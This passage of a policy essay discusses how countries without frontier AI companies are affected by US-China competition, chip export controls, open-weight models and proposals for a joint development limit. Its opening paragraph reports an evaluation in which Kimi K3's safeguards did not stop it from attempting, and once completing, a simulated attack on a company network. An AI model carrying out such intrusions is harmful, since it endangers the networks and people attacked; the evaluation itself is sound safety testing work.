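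Those models are a useful alternative, but they are also dangerous. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 in July 2026. The testers had it attack a simulated company network, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying, and it completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The strongest closed models, with their safeguards switched off, succeeded in six or seven. A joint limit would deprive users of stronger successors, but it would also protect them from attackers using those successors.

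### Countries with no frontier company

Most governments have to consider dominance by either the United States or China. Suppose, again for illustration, that racing gives the United States a 60% chance of dominating the world, that an American slowdown or a joint limit gives it 10%, and that China's chances are as before. If Brazil thinks dominance by either power would be half as bad as extinction, its expected loss is 0.48 from an American race, about 0.41 from an American slowdown and 0.19 from a joint limit. Brazil should want the United States to slow down even if China does not. An American ally that feared Chinese dominance just as much, but put the loss from American dominance at only 0.1, would still prefer the race to the slowdown, because its expected loss would be 0.29 rather than 0.37. The joint limit is best for both countries.

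Allies had concrete reasons to worry about American dominance in 2026. Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment note in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (2026) that the June cut-off came less than two weeks after Anthropic had extended its Mythos model to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. Washington also temporarily stopped OpenAI from releasing GPT-5.6 to the public. Woodward and Rogoyski add that allied businesses and government users had no contractual remedy. They argue that such models are becoming part of national cyber defence, so a government that loses access could be weaker against attackers who still have it. They don't think this is an emergency yet, because most break-ins still exploit basic security failings.

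Winter-Levy expects the outcome for these countries to depend on how fast AI advances and how large the gap is between the best models and cheap alternatives. Fast progress and a large gap, a combination the article calls "Chokepoint World", give Washington both the means and the motive to ration access. American chip controls help create this combination, so Anthropic's good scenario for 2028 is close to the one in which other democracies have the least bargaining power. The exceptions are countries that supply something the United States needs, as the Netherlands does with ASML's machines.

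Chip controls can also hurt countries that have no quarrel with Washington. Malaysia attracted 123.5 billion ringgit of investment in data centres and cloud computing in the first nine months of 2026, according to *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026). Some of those projects depend on demand from Chinese companies, which the American rule of November 2026 now restricts. *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (CNA, 2026) reports that the government told operators to obey the rule, and that analysts expect slower growth. Malaysia thus has to enforce a policy it had no part in making, with some losses to its own industry. The size of those losses is not yet clear, since American and other customers may take up the space.

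Washington may also be able to reach foreign data centres through the companies that run them. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), a review of 775 data centres outside the United States, suggests that authority over American operators could be Washington's most far-reaching tool after export controls. A government with a large data centre on its own soil can therefore still depend on American decisions.

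Chip controls are not the main obstacle everywhere. *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025) found that every option it considered for Brazil and Mexico to train their own models needed far fewer chips than a proposed ceiling of 50,000 per country. Efficient hardware and electricity grids were bigger problems. But these were modest national models, not frontier ones. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the cost of training the leading models multiplies by two to three and a half each year, and that the United States and China control about 90% of computing power. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) gives figures of about three-quarters for the United States and 15% for China. Even without export controls, nearly all countries would be unable to build a frontier model, so open-weight models matter a great deal to them.

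A joint limit would lower these countries' risk without requiring them to choose a side, but it could also be set without them. After Trump and Xi met in September 2026, García Herrero (2026), in *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*, complained that neither country meant to slow down and that the rest of the world, including Europe, was not part of the conversation. Vashistha (2026), in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race*, makes a similar complaint about who decides how companies build and test AI. The governments left out may not want what American safety campaigners want. The Irish Times' *AI might kill us all but we want it* (2026) reports that developing countries hope AI will let them skip whole stages of development. A long freeze would delay those hoped-for gains, a loss that is not included in the small model.

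Hatz's review of nuclear history suggests how a limit could fail because a rival distrusts its purpose. In 1946 the United States offered, under the Baruch Plan, to hand control of atomic energy to an international body. The Soviet Union refused, partly because it saw the plan as a way to preserve American nuclear dominance. Hatz also warns that a club of advanced states that controls the key inputs risks dividing the world into those who have the technology and those who don't.

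Some proposals try to avoid this. "Chips for Peace", which Hatz describes, would combine domestic safety rules and limits on chip sales to outsiders with a promise to share the benefits of AI widely. The Secure Chips Agreement in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would let China regain access to advanced chips if inspectors could verify its assurances, which present American controls don't offer. Countries with no frontier company could press for terms like these. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that none of them on its own can match American or Chinese AI, but together they can keep a real choice between the two. They would have the most influence over a joint limit before Washington and Beijing settled its terms, because afterwards both would have a reason to resist changes.
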